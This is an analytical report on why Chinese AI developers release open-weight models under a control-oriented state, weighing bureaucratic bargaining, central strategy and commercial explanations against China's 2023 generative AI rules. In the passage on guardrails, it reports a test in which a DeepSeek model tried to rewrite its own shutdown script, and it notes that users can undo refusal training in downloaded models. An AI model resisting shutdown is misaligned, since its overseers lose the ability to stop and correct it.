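# Why Chinese AI firms release open weights under a control-oriented state

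## Open weights and the Chinese bodies that regulate AI

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Some companies keep their models on their own servers and sell access to them. Others publish open-weight models, which anyone can download as a file, run and modify. Chinese companies publish many of the world's most capable open-weight models.

Chinese AI firms release open weights under a government that censors online speech, requires public AI services to go through a regulator before launch, and treats advanced technology as a matter of national security. Open releases are hard to reconcile with this control, because a company can delete a model it has published but cannot recall existing copies or see how people use them. Since DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up, published its R1 model in January 2025, observers have speculated that Beijing would force companies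 to keep their models closed. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026), who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, notes that the releases have continued. He has no doubt that the government could stop them, by law or by other means. Officials have therefore either decided to allow the releases or not yet decided to forbid them, a distinction that matters for predicting how long the releases will last.

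### Weights, source code and hosted services

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to billions or trillions of dials that an algorithm adjusts until the system can predict text, with much of what the model has learned stored in the final settings. Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Anyone with the weights file and enough hardware can run the model.

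Open source is a stricter standard than open weights. In ordinary software it means that anyone may read, change and redistribute the source code. For an AI model, the definition kept by the non-profit Open Source Initiative also requires the training code and a detailed account of the training data. Very few developers release all of this. A public consortium in Switzerland published the weights, data and training code of its national model, but none of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe. The leading Chinese models are typical. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) compared four Chinese model families and found that all four developers had published weights, architecture, code and a technical report. DeepSeek and Zhipu used the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with a model,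 and Moonshot added only a requirement to credit it in very large commercial products.

A provider that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor or block what people do with downloaded copies. Suppose someone asks a model for working code to break into a hospital's network. On a hosted service, meaning a website, app or programming interface (API) that runs on the provider's servers, the provider can filter the request, block the answer, keep a log and suspend the account. If users find a way round the filter, the provider can close it for everybody the same day. If the same person runs a downloaded copy, the provider never learns of the request. The only safeguard left inside the model is any training it has had to refuse such requests, and a moderately skilled user can undo that. The provider still decides what goes into a model before release, whether to publish the next version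 and what the licence permits, although licence terms won't stop a criminal.

A hosted model's guardrails, the filters and monitoring around it, are not included when its weights are released. DeepSeek built its risk policy of 3 December 2026 around this fact, according to 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the business news outlet Yicai. In one test by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

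Webster estimates that the hardware to run the most capable models at full capacity costs millions of dollars, so most users rely on a hosting company even when the weights are open. That company doesn't have to be the developer or be in China. An American cloud company can serve a Chinese model to its own customers under its own rules, and a regulator in Beijing has no control over that service.

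### The developers and their users

Six companies come up repeatedly in the debate. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) and MiniMax are young firms that mainly build AI models. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, are large internet companies that need customers for their cloud businesses. Tencent, Baidu, Xiaomi and others also publish models.

These firms differ in what they release openly, and their practices change over time. Moonshot put the weights of its flagship online in early November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Alibaba sold the strongest version of its Qwen 3.6 series only through an API, then resumed publishing its top "Max" models with Qwen 3.8. MiniMax moved from closed models to open ones, and ByteDance published eight to nine times as many open models and other files in 2025 as in 2024, according to Hugging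 Face (2026), which runs the main website for sharing models.

Nobody can count the users of a file that circulates freely, so every adoption figure is a proxy. The most common is downloads from Hugging Face. Meinhardt and colleagues put the Chinese share at 17.1% for the year to August 2025, just ahead of the American 15.8%. By spring 2026 it had reached 41%, according to *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* (龙), which takes its figures from Hugging Face's own report. Alibaba's Qwen is the largest family, though estimates of its downloads vary widely. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open models, puts Qwen's total at close to a billion by March 2026. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports more than three billion in the six months to August alone. Growth is unlikely to explain so wide a gap, and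 the two counts probably include different things.

A second weakness of download totals is that they mostly measure small models, while the models that might worry a security official have more than 100 billion parameters. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date and those with more than 100 billion for 1%, according to the summary of another Hugging Face report in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*.

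OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, gives a better view of the large ones. In the week of 23 to 29 November 2026, it handled 252 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. 刘 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍* that seven of its ten busiest models were Chinese and took 65.8% of the traffic, while the other three, all American, took 7.3%. A year earlier, none of the platform's leading models was Chinese. Most of this traffic goes to open models. In August, Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten busiest, seven of them Chinese.

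These numbers somewhat overstate the Chinese firms' position. OpenRouter counts only the requests that pass through it, which leaves out companies' own APIs, private installations and consumer apps. Its customers also divide their spending among models differently from their tokens. In coding, one of the largest categories of spending on the platform, non-Chinese models held seven of the top ten places by revenue. They also held all of the top ten places on Artificial Analysis's widely used index of model ability, where Kimi K3.1 Pro came eleventh, 18 points behind the leader. On some benchmarks, the best open models match the scores of the best closed ones two to five months later, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). The gap is much larger in scientific work. On one test, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

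Still, developers abroad build on Chinese weights. South Korean accounts published 1,845 models on Hugging Face between January and August 2026, and 49.3% of them had a Chinese model as their base, up from 1.2% in 2023. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026), another Global Times article, attributes these figures to a Korean think tank.

| Developer | What it releases, late 2026 | Adoption |
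|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Weights of its V4 and V4.1 Flash models, mostly under the MIT licence; also an app and API (ChinaTechNews) | 1st and 3rd on OpenRouter; one model handled 100 trillion tokens in a week (刘) |
| Moonshot AI | Weights of Kimi K3 and its flagship K3.1 Pro; also subscriptions and an API (TechNode) | 8th on OpenRouter |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Weights of its GLM-5 series, including GLM-5.2; also an API (Webster) | 4th on OpenRouter |
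| Alibaba | Weights of Qwen 3.8, from a 27-billion-parameter model to "Max"; also cloud services (Webster) | More than 170,000 models derived from Qwen (凤凰网科技) |
| MiniMax | Mostly open models since its move away from closed ones; also an API (Hugging Face) | 7th on OpenRouter |
| ByteDance | Weights of smaller models; its flagship Doubao models only as a hosted service | Mainly its own apps, which OpenRouter does not count |

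### The agencies

The top Party and state leadership in Beijing, known as the centre, sets priorities and can overrule the ministries and everyone else. Day to day, a company deals with several agencies that want different things from it.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and aims to keep AI services within the political limits on speech. It also serves as the office of a Party commission chaired by Xi Jinping, which gives it unusual influence. Before a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, it must complete a CAC procedure called filing. The CAC can delay a filing, order changes, impose fines and tell app stores to remove a product. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, the CAC told app stores to remove Didi's app, and a year later it fined the company about 8 billion yuan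 (1.2 billion dollars). But filing applies to services, and a file of weights on a foreign website is not in itself a service to the Chinese public. The CAC, the agency most concerned with content, therefore has its strongest control over public services, which people can bypass by downloading the weights.

The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) treats AI as a trade issue. It wants Chinese technology to sell abroad and wants leverage in disputes with Washington. MOFCOM and the science ministry keep an export catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only under licence. In August 2020 they added recommendation algorithms, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. Since 16 October 2026, companies have also had to record exports of listed technologies with MOFCOM before they take place.

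The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology wants to use AI to modernise factories and create demand for Chinese chips. It issues telecoms licences, steers technical standards and picks companies for pilot schemes. It also supervises the OpenAtom Foundation, China's main open-source software foundation, so it has its own stake in openness. The Ministry of Science and Technology wants research breakthroughs and less dependence on foreign technology. It can award or withhold research money and leads on the rules for ethics review.

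The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, wants growth and the use of AI across the economy. It has a say over large investment projects, including data centres, and houses the office that screens foreign investment for security risks. A start-up that needs computing power or foreign capital therefore has reason to stay on good terms with the commission.

The Ministry of Public Security runs the police, and the Ministry of State Security handles counter-espionage. They are concerned with cybercrime, leaks and the loss of valuable people and technology to other countries. They can investigate a firm, detain its staff or stop them from leaving the country. Meinhardt and colleagues cite reports of travel restrictions on some DeepSeek executives as evidence that official attention can harm a firm as well as help it.

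Local governments mostly want successful companies in their territory. They offer money, cheap computing and contracts, which they can also withdraw. Some now direct support to organisations that work with open-source communities. Local governments are also customers, and by March 2025 at least 72 local government agencies had built DeepSeek models into their systems.

### Development and security

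Seven bodies led by the CAC issued China's 2023 rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures, which commit the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". Webster connects the phrase to Xi's 2014 statement that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. The Mandarin word *anquan* generally covers both "security" and "safety", so the phrase can apply to a chatbot's political mistakes, a stolen trade secret and an AI system that escapes human control. Because the phrase does not rank the two goals, officials can quote the part about development when they want to allow a release, or the part about security when they want to block it.

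Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 was similarly mixed. He called for encouraging open source, which some listeners took as a final decision in favour of open weights. He also called for greater awareness of risk and closed by demanding better measures against loss of control. Webster concludes that the leadership has embraced open models without settling how to balance them against control. That seems the better reading, partly because the phrase about open source goes back to a national AI plan of 2017, when language model weights were not yet an issue.

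Webster also suspects that the puzzle is partly of foreign making, since it assumes that Chinese leaders ought to see open weights as a threat. The four explanations on offer differ on exactly that point:

- Open release is a central strategy, which the leadership promotes in order to spread Chinese technology and strengthen Chinese industry; Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, reads it this way.
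- It is the product of bureaucratic bargaining, in which agencies with different aims hold one another in check and none has been able to impose a ban.
- It is a commercial choice that the state tolerates, made by companies that are short of chips and need users, investors and talent.
- It is harmless to a control system that already watches services, platforms and users inside China so closely that it has no need to stop downloads.

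More than one of these explanations can be true of the same release. They differ most on what would end the releases. If open weights are a central strategy, the top leadership would have to change its mind. If they result from bargaining within the state, one ministry would only have to win an argument. If they are a commercial choice, they will last until closed models are more profitable. If existing controls make downloads tolerable to the state, the releases could end over a danger those controls cannot contain, such as a cyberattack from abroad using a Chinese model.

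## How scholars explain bargaining among ministries, firms and the Party leadership

The bargaining explanation of open weights rests on the theory of fragmented authoritarianism, which the American political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg set out in *Policy Making in China* (1988). In this theory, Chinese policy emerges from bargaining among agencies and localities whose authority overlaps below the top leadership. The leaders can overrule any of them, but they depend on the agencies for information and for carrying out decisions, so the agencies' interests shape what the leaders hear and what happens to their orders.

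### Overlapping authority

Many Chinese officials have two bosses. Dialogue Earth's *The logic behind China's centralisation of environmental oversight* gives the example of a city's environmental protection bureau, which reports up a vertical line (*tiao*) to the provincial bureau and the ministry in Beijing, and also works under the city's mayor on the horizontal line (*kuai*). If the ministry wants a polluting factory shut and the mayor wants to keep its jobs, the bureau must find a compromise or disobey one of them.

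Chinese ministries and provinces have the same rank, so neither can give the other a binding order. A ministry that needs a province's land, or a permit from another ministry, has to persuade the other side or offer it something. *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (Lieberthal and Lampton 1992) therefore defines bargaining as negotiation over resources among units that can in effect veto one another. For a large data centre, for example, the state planning commission has a say over the investment, the province controls the land, and the industry ministry wants Chinese chips inside. Each can hold up the project, so each can ask for something in return for its consent.

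The economic reforms of the 1980s gave officials more to bargain with. Many local governments and agencies acquired money outside the central budget and could spend it on their own priorities. Leaders punished officials less often for backing proposals that lost, so officials argued harder. Leaders also asked for serious feasibility studies, which agencies used to gather evidence for projects they already wanted.

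In Lieberthal and Lampton's account, authority was most fragmented between the ministries and the provinces, but the centre was not weak. Above that level, small "leading groups" under senior politicians coordinated whole clusters of agencies, and personal relationships mattered more than formal boundaries. The premier's research institutes competed with the ministries to convince him, rather than trading resources with him. Nina Halpern, a contributor to their book, calls this "competitive persuasion". No law stopped the top leaders from redistributing power as they liked, but they had difficulty getting people to comply. Officials tended to ignore or work around vague and inconsistent instructions, and an unenthusiastic province could slow a project down.

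The evidence for the theory is limited. Lieberthal and Lampton sort the state into six clusters of agencies, and foreign researchers had extensive access only to the economic cluster. No researcher had regular access to serving ministers or anyone above them. When contributors to the 1992 book examined personnel management, education and the army, they found much less bargaining. Lieberthal and Lampton conclude that officials are more likely to bargain when tangible resources are at stake, the parties need each other and the rules are unclear.

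Open weights meet these conditions only in part. Computing subsidies, cloud revenue and leverage in trade talks are tangible, and rules written for online services barely cover downloadable files, so bargaining is plausible among MOFCOM, the industry ministry, the planning commission and local governments. It is less plausible over censorship and state security, which belong to parts of the state where researchers found little bargaining or could not investigate. The theory may therefore explain disputes over exports well but disputes over political content poorly.

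### How firms and other outsiders enter the bargaining

The early research dealt mainly with officials. Mertha (2009), in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0*, argues that journalists, non-governmental organisations, business owners and officials from marginal agencies had since joined the bargaining. Mertha calls them policy entrepreneurs. They look for an agency whose official duties give it a reason to support them, and they describe the issue in terms that let the agency take part in the debate.

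Mertha's main evidence comes from about 80 interviews on three dam projects in south-west China. At Dujiangyan in Sichuan, opponents shifted the debate from economic development, which was the government's framing, to protecting a 2,000-year-old irrigation system. This gave the cultural relics authorities grounds to intervene, and the province cancelled the dam in August 2003. On the Nu River, environmental officials and activists delayed a plan for 13 hydropower stations until a new law on environmental assessment took effect, and Premier Wen Jiabao suspended the plan in February 2004. At Pubugou, between 50,000 and 100,000 residents occupied the dam site in a dispute over compensation. They lost the sympathy of officials and the press because they protested openly. The police cracked down, and the residents won only a year's delay.

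Mertha then turned to foreign trade, a field where outsiders should have had little influence. In 2001 Huang Fajing, who owned a cigarette lighter company in Wenzhou, learned that the European Union was planning child-safety rules for cheap lighters. Local and national agencies turned him away because lighters had no strategic importance. He paid for a conference, invited 17 factory owners and the press, and presented the rules as another case of foreigners holding China back. MOFCOM's new Fair Trade Bureau, which was looking for a first case, took up the issue, and Huang joined its delegations to Europe. In 2006 the EU adopted a decision that no longer depended on the price threshold the Chinese side had objected to.

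Huang succeeded because an agency needed something to do. He was also lucky that Vice-Premier Wu Yi met the local lighter association on a tour of the province and that senior officials from the bureau visited Wenzhou immediately afterwards. It is hard to tell how much his own campaign contributed. Mertha's interviews ended in 2008. Xi Jinping has since taken power and tightened control of the press, so a media campaign would be less useful to an AI company today than a friendly ministry.

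Local leaders' careers depend partly on growth and new industries, so cities and provinces compete for large internet firms with subsidies and loose enforcement. Cheng and Lim (2025) give several examples in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*. Wuhan allowed Baidu to run fully driverless taxis commercially in 2022, when no national law settled who was liable for an accident. Meituan began drone deliveries in Shenzhen in 2021, two years before the national aviation regulator approved them. JD.com tested delivery drones across Shaanxi from 2017 with the province's permission, and a year later the regulator put the company in charge of a national pilot scheme there. Firms also try to build good relationships with officials. Hanming Fang and colleagues, whom Cheng and Lim cite, examined 6,541 annual company records from 2007 to 2018 and found that firms spent more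 on entertainment and donations when local leaders changed.

Rivalry among agencies in Beijing also gives firms more freedom to act. Until 2018, MOFCOM, the planning commission and a third agency shared responsibility for competition law. Yukyung Yeo describes this arrangement in a Pacific Affairs review of *High Wire*, Angela Huyue Zhang's 2024 book on Chinese technology regulation, and adds that rivalries continued inside the single regulator that replaced the three. A firm with several supervisors can approach the most sympathetic one, or operate where none of them has clear responsibility.

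Local protection helps a company that publishes weights less than it helps one that runs taxis. Wuhan can decide which vehicles drive on its streets, but a model on Hugging Face is available everywhere at once. A city can give an AI company money, computing power and political support, but it can't license the release or shield it from a ministry in Beijing that objects.

### The technology crackdown of 2020–2022

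Rivalry among regulators protected internet firms only while the top leadership approved of them. Angela Zhang, a law professor, explained her theory of how that protection ends in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *How China Regulates Tech*. She describes Chinese technology regulation as hierarchical, volatile and fragile.

Hierarchy means that regulators follow the leaders above them. While the leaders favour an industry, or their wishes are unclear, regulators do very little. Once the leaders signal that they want to restrain the industry, each agency has a reason to prove its loyalty, and together the agencies do too much. This makes enforcement volatile, with long lax periods and sudden severity. Angela Zhang uses "fragility" to mean that the results are often bad even when the intentions are good. Harsh measures frighten investors and cause unintended damage. News of the damage gets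 lost or distorted before it reaches the leaders, so they change course late and abruptly.

The tolerant period lasted for years. Many Chinese internet companies had raised foreign money through variable interest entities, contractual structures that give investors a claim on a company's profits but not ownership of its Chinese licences. Angela Zhang explained in a Project Syndicate interview, republished by The Strategist, that MOFCOM and other authorities avoided reviewing mergers by firms that used this structure because its legal status was doubtful. Without these reviews, the largest firms accumulated great market power.

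In October 2020, Alibaba co-founder Jack Ma gave a speech challenging China's system of financial regulation, days before his payments and lending company Ant Group was due to sell shares to the public. Investors valued Ant at about $320 billion, more than JPMorgan, partly because it presented itself as a technology company and so avoided the licences and capital rules that apply to banks. Financial regulators reported the matter to the top leadership, and the authorities halted the share sale two days before it was due. Many foreign reports described this as punishment for Ma's speech. Angela Zhang thinks the regulators really feared a financial bubble, and that the speech helped turn a dispute about one company into a campaign against the industry.

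Other agencies followed. On 24 December 2020 the competition regulator announced in a single sentence that it was investigating Alibaba for making merchants choose between its platform and its rivals'. Alibaba's shares fell by more than 13% on the next trading day, a loss of over 100 billion dollars. In April 2021 the regulator fined the company 2.8 billion dollars, which was the largest competition fine in Chinese history but less than 3% of that loss. The shares rose by 7% because investors had feared worse. HKU Bulletin's *China’s Jumpy Take on Tech* (2022) reports that the campaign spread to financial technology, social media, e-commerce, ride-hailing and food delivery. In July 2021 the CAC had Didi's app removed from stores.

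In early 2022, about 18 months after the campaign began, the leadership clearly signaled that it was easing off. By then the economy was slowing and Alibaba had lost more than three-quarters of its market value. Project Syndicate's *Angela Huyue Zhang Says More…* puts the cost to all the firms at over a trillion dollars. The easing was uneven. The CAC fined Didi in July 2022, months after those signals, so an agency with a security case may continue after the economic campaign is over.

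The theory fits the crackdown closely, but this is weak evidence for it because Angela Zhang started writing the book as the crackdown was ending and built the theory largely to explain it. She also applies it to China's Covid controls, which went from severe lockdowns to almost no restrictions within days. A better test is her prediction in the book's last chapter that AI regulation will stay lax "until something really bad happened", as she put it to Hendrix. Yeo objects that we don't yet know what would trigger stricter regulation. Yeo also doubts that American caution about regulating AI will restrain Beijing, because Xi has tied cybersecurity to national security since 2014 and the CAC already intervenes in companies' governance.

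It is also unclear what happens after the damage. Angela Zhang told Hendrix that the harm eventually forces leaders to retreat, but in Yeo's summary of the book, the Party can use lost confidence in the market to justify more intervention. The leaders retreated in 2022, when the damage was harming some of China's largest private employers. They might be slower to retreat if they believed that a published model had endangered the state.

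### Has authority moved upwards?

In Angela Zhang's account, regulators spend most of their time waiting for a signal. Some scholars think that for AI the signal is now permanent, because Xi's government treats the whole field as a matter of national security. They call this securitisation, and it shifts authority towards the centre and the security bodies. JFIR's *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?* (2021) contrasts Xi's reforms, which strengthened coordination by the Party centre, with Deng Xiaoping's, which relied on trial and error and allowed considerable local autonomy. Some critics conclude that fragmented authoritarianism no longer explains Chinese policy well, and others want to replace it.

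Bartley (2025), in *China’s AI Development Trajectory*, applies the argument to AI. After Beijing published its national AI plan in 2017, local governments led much of the work, building industrial parks and competing for companies. This worked as long as China could buy abroad what it lacked. American export bans then cut off advanced chips, and local subsidies could not replace them. China had aimed to make 70% of its own semiconductors by 2025, but it made an estimated 30% in 2024. Bartley dates the move to central coordination from 2022, when the central government had realised that local initiative was not delivering what it wanted. In July 2025 Xi publicly criticised local governments for "reckless investment" in strategic industries.

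This evidence has gaps. One of the two policy documents Bartley cites for the turn after 2022 is a 2021 plan for data centres. Xi's criticism also suggests that, three years after the turn, local governments were still investing without following central direction. Most of the examples concern chips and computing infrastructure, which are scarce and expensive, so central allocation has an obvious purpose. Model weights cost almost nothing to copy, and private companies produce them.

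Bartley proposes a hybrid in which local governments and markets keep their freedom in ordinary sectors, while the Party takes direct control of technologies it considers strategically vital, including AI. If this account of securitisation is right, the central leadership should make the decision on open weights, but we can't infer from this what it would decide. Worry about American sanctions could lead it to promote open models to make other countries depend on Chinese technology, or to restrict them to keep an advantage at home.

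Other scholars have tried to account for both strong leaders and competing agents. Kjeld Erik Brødsgaard uses the term "integrated fragmentation". The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Beyond Fragmentation* proposes "flexible authoritarianism", in which the leadership sets broad goals and officials pursue them freely within unwritten limits that everyone understands. Flexible authoritarianism describes an AI company's position rather well, but it is hard to test because outsiders learn where an unwritten limit was only after someone has crossed it.

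Scholars disagree partly because they work in different fields. In *A Political Give and Take*, an interview published by the Chinese business school CKGSB, the interviewee says that specialists on China's domestic politics, who have documented fragmentation within the state since the 1980s, differ greatly from scholars of international relations, who tend to assume a more unified state. Scholars from the two fields can therefore start from different assumptions about whether anyone in Beijing planned a particular model release.

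### State shareholders, subsidies and contracts

The centre could also influence releases from inside the companies, without any ministry publishing a rule. Cheng and Lim looked for such channels in company constitutions, annual reports, procurement contracts and policy documents, and used press and academic sources to fill the gaps. They studied the state as investor, regulator and procurer.

Cheng and Lim's ownership data cover 15 companies that the science ministry named "AI National Champions" between 2017 and 2019, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and Xiaomi. In December 2024 the state's average stake in them was 6.17%. The state held no shares in ten of the companies, and its 41.6% stake in the surveillance company Hikvision accounts for nearly half of that average. Cheng and Lim write at one point that the state holds shares in only three of the firms, but their table lists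 five.

The state can gain influence over a company through a small stake. The state-owned operator China Mobile held about 12% of iFlytek, a speech recognition company, in 2021. It nominates a director who sits on iFlytek's strategy committee, which advises on research priorities and major investments. A fund controlled by the CAC has bought small stakes, known as golden shares, in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba. Golden shares are often 1% of a company, but they can come with a board seat and a veto over important decisions. Where the state owns no stake, founders often hold positions in national political bodies, and companies can also use these positions to lobby. In 2022, Robin Li, the head of Baidu, used his seat on the state's top advisory body to propose rules that would speed up the commercial use of driverless cars, in which Baidu had invested heavily.

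The state regulates with money as well as orders. Shenzhen sets aside up to 500 million yuan a year (about 69 million dollars) for research on AI models and their training. Cheng and Lim treat such subsidies as a form of regulation, because companies that want the money have to follow national priorities. The state also buys AI systems but limits what suppliers may do with government data, so firms often train on public, synthetic or proprietary data instead. This matters for open release because a company that had trained its model on police or hospital records would find it much harder to publish the weights.

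These documents show that the channels exist, but not how often anyone uses them, and Cheng and Lim say they are not trying to measure outcomes. The study gives no example of a company changing a product because a state director asked. The list of champions also predates the current generation of start-ups and omits DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax, so the low average state stake in the listed firms isn't evidence of how much the state owns of those four.

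Chen and Xu, in *State, Society, and Market*, similarly argue that the state, firms and the public together produced the rules on online content and the systems that limit children's gaming. Their evidence comes from laws, policy papers and company statements. They chose these two fields partly because public and private actors visibly interact there, and they leave politically sensitive fields for separate study. Cooperation over children's gaming is therefore limited evidence about what happens when the security ministries object to a model.

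### What each explanation predicts about open weights

These theories do not match the four explanations of Chinese open release one to one. Fragmented authoritarianism supports the bargaining explanation. Securitisation is compatible with either a central strategy of openness or a central ban. Angela Zhang's account mostly fits commercial choice under official tolerance, though she warns that the tolerance can end suddenly. She also describes the CAC as most worried about online services large enough to mobilise public opinion. This gives some support to the idea that existing controls are enough, since a weights file reaches a mass audience only when someone builds a service on it.

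The explanations lead to different expectations about who acts first and how, what firms can get, and what would end the releases.

| Explanation | Who acts first | Main instrument | What firms can win | What would end or restrict releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central strategy | The top leadership, with a specific instruction or incentive to publish weights | National plans, funding and state purchasing | Money and better terms, but no change of direction | A new aim at the top, which reaches all major firms at about the same time |
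| Bureaucratic bargaining | A ministry, within its own area of responsibility | Draft rules, licences and catalogues | Exemptions, delays and softer wording, usually with help from a sympathetic agency | One agency defeats the others or wins the leaders' support |
| Commercial choice that the state tolerates | The company | Licence terms, prices and release dates | Little, because officials have asked for little | Closed models become more profitable, at different times for different firms |
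| Existing controls are enough | A regulator, when someone offers a service to the Chinese public | Filing, app-store removals and controls on accounts | Some flexibility on services, with nothing to negotiate over weights | Serious harm that controls on services cannot contain |

If a central strategy explains the open releases, there should be evidence of it from before the companies acted, such as an order, a subsidy tied to publication or a target for releases. General praise for open source, which goes back to the 2017 plan, is not enough. The explanation would be weaker if companies published their best weights before the leadership encouraged them to, or if a large company switched its flagship model to closed weights without any official reaction.

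If ministries, firms and Party leaders bargain over policy, some of their disagreement should reach the public record. The clearest sign would be a draft rule that a ministry weakens after identifiable companies or agencies object. A strict rule that passes quickly and unchanged would count against the bargaining explanation, as would a decision the leaders impose that no ministry proposed. A rule that several ministries sign together is poor evidence either way, because they might have negotiated it or the leaders might have told them to sign.

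If companies decide whether to release weights for commercial reasons, those in different financial positions should behave differently under the same policy. A firm with a large cloud business can profit from an open model in ways that a start-up without one cannot, and either may change its release policy when its finances change. This explanation would be weaker if companies with very different businesses all changed their release policies within weeks of an official signal, and weaker still if officials blocked a release that a company wanted to make.

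If officials allow open weights because they think existing controls on services are enough, regulators should tighten the rules for chatbots and apps while leaving downloadable weights alone. If officials instead required a licence or security review for the weights themselves, without a serious incident first, they would show that they did not think those controls were enough. The explanation would then fail even if firms kept releasing weights.

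Official silence is weaker evidence than it seems. It is consistent with tolerance, a deadlock between ministries or confidence in existing controls, and it could also conceal a private instruction from a regulator or a state-appointed director. Actions that involve a sacrifice are more informative, such as a company giving up revenue to keep a model open or a ministry withdrawing a proposal it has already published.

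A crackdown like that of 2020 would be the hardest outcome to interpret, because many ministries would take part and it could look like bargaining. The order of events would distinguish the two. In a crackdown, the leaders signal first, agencies then compete to be strict, and firms win no concessions until the economic damage becomes obvious. In bargaining, a ministry proposes a rule, others resist it, and concessions come before the rule takes effect.

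## The 2023 generative AI rules and political content controls

China's first binding rules on generative AI began as a strict draft and took effect in a much milder form. The CAC, acting alone, published the draft for comment on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. The draft required companies to guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data, most of which came from millions of websites, and to ensure that everything their chatbots wrote was true. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan (2023) called the training data requirement potentially impossible to meet.

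### From the April draft to the July text

The comment period closed on 10 May. On 10 July the CAC and six other agencies issued the final text, the Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 August. Sun and Zeng's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* and Angela Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) both compare the draft and final texts article by article. Inside Privacy's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* notes that the final text no longer required companies to check users' real names.

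| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Illegal output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop, remove and report it, with no three-month deadline |
| User data | No profiling of users from what they type | No such ban |
| Misuse by users | Suspend or end the service, even for breaches of commercial or social ethics | Warn or restrict the user, and only for illegal acts |
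| Penalties | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, suspension or termination | Penalties under existing laws, or suspension |

The rules now explicitly required companies under inspection to give inspectors technical and data support. They also extended to foreign services that people in mainland China can reach, and placed duties on users as well as providers.

Article 4 still requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Those who lobbied for looser rules won concessions on cost and liability but none on political speech. This fits Lieberthal and Lampton's view that officials bargain mainly over tangible resources.

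### Who softened the draft

Sheehan describes Chinese AI policy as a funnel with four layers. A change such as the arrival of ChatGPT creates a problem. Xi's priorities and Party ideology determine how officials understand it. Scholars, companies and journalists then argue about solutions, and the bureaucracy turns some of their ideas into rules. Xi sets the direction and can veto the result, but Sheehan found no sign that he had managed the details of AI regulation. State media often credit Xi with directing policy in other fields, but they had not done so for the AI rules.

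Sheehan's best evidence in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) comes from two earlier sets of rules. Sheehan traces the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms to the Party's alarm at a news app whose software chose the stories. A magazine article about the dangerous deadlines that apps set for delivery riders then led officials to add protections for workers. Tencent persuaded regulators to replace the word "deepfakes" with the blander "deep synthesis" in the 2022 rules on synthetic media. In both cases, people outside the government changed the scope or wording of a rule that the CAC had wanted for content control.

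The evidence of outside influence is weaker for the 2023 rules. Sun and Zeng think several changes came from comments by companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and by research institutes linked to the industry ministry. They base this on similarities between the final text and public statements about the draft. They also report that the CAC approved a text internally on 23 May, 13 days after comments closed and seven weeks before the joint release. Without seeing that text, outsiders cannot tell whether the CAC made concessions to companies in May or to other agencies in June.

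Three of the new signatories, the science ministry, the industry ministry and the state planning commission, promote AI, and Angela Zhang calls them a counterweight to the CAC. The final text gained three articles that encourage innovation, data sharing and international cooperation. It also cited the law on scientific and technological progress, which the science ministry oversees, as part of its legal basis. Zhang concludes that the Interim Measures appear to be a compromise reached after intense negotiations.

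The number of signatures proves little, because the CAC normally drafts rules alone and brings in other agencies at the end. According to Sheehan, it does this to win their support and help with enforcement. Three agencies, including the CAC, signed the 2022 rules, and four signed the 2021 rules. Which agencies signed is more informative, because neither the science ministry nor the planning commission had signed the two earlier rules, and both joined just as the text became friendlier to industry.

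Bargaining is therefore the most likely explanation of the changes, but an instruction from the top to favour growth could have produced the same text. The leadership had reasons to give one, because the economy was weak in 2023, youth unemployment passed 20% in June, and the technology crackdown had frightened investors. Angela Zhang herself reads the Interim Measures partly as a signal meant to restore investors' confidence. Her account is also not independent of Sun and Zeng's, because Jingxian Zeng was the research assistant on her article.

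Scholars took part in the public debate and in the technical work that followed. Zhang Linghan, a law professor whom Sheehan names among the notable voices on AI governance, welcomed the final text in the magazine Caijing. She argued that failing to develop AI was the biggest threat to national security. She was later listed among the drafters of the safety standard that companies now use when they file.

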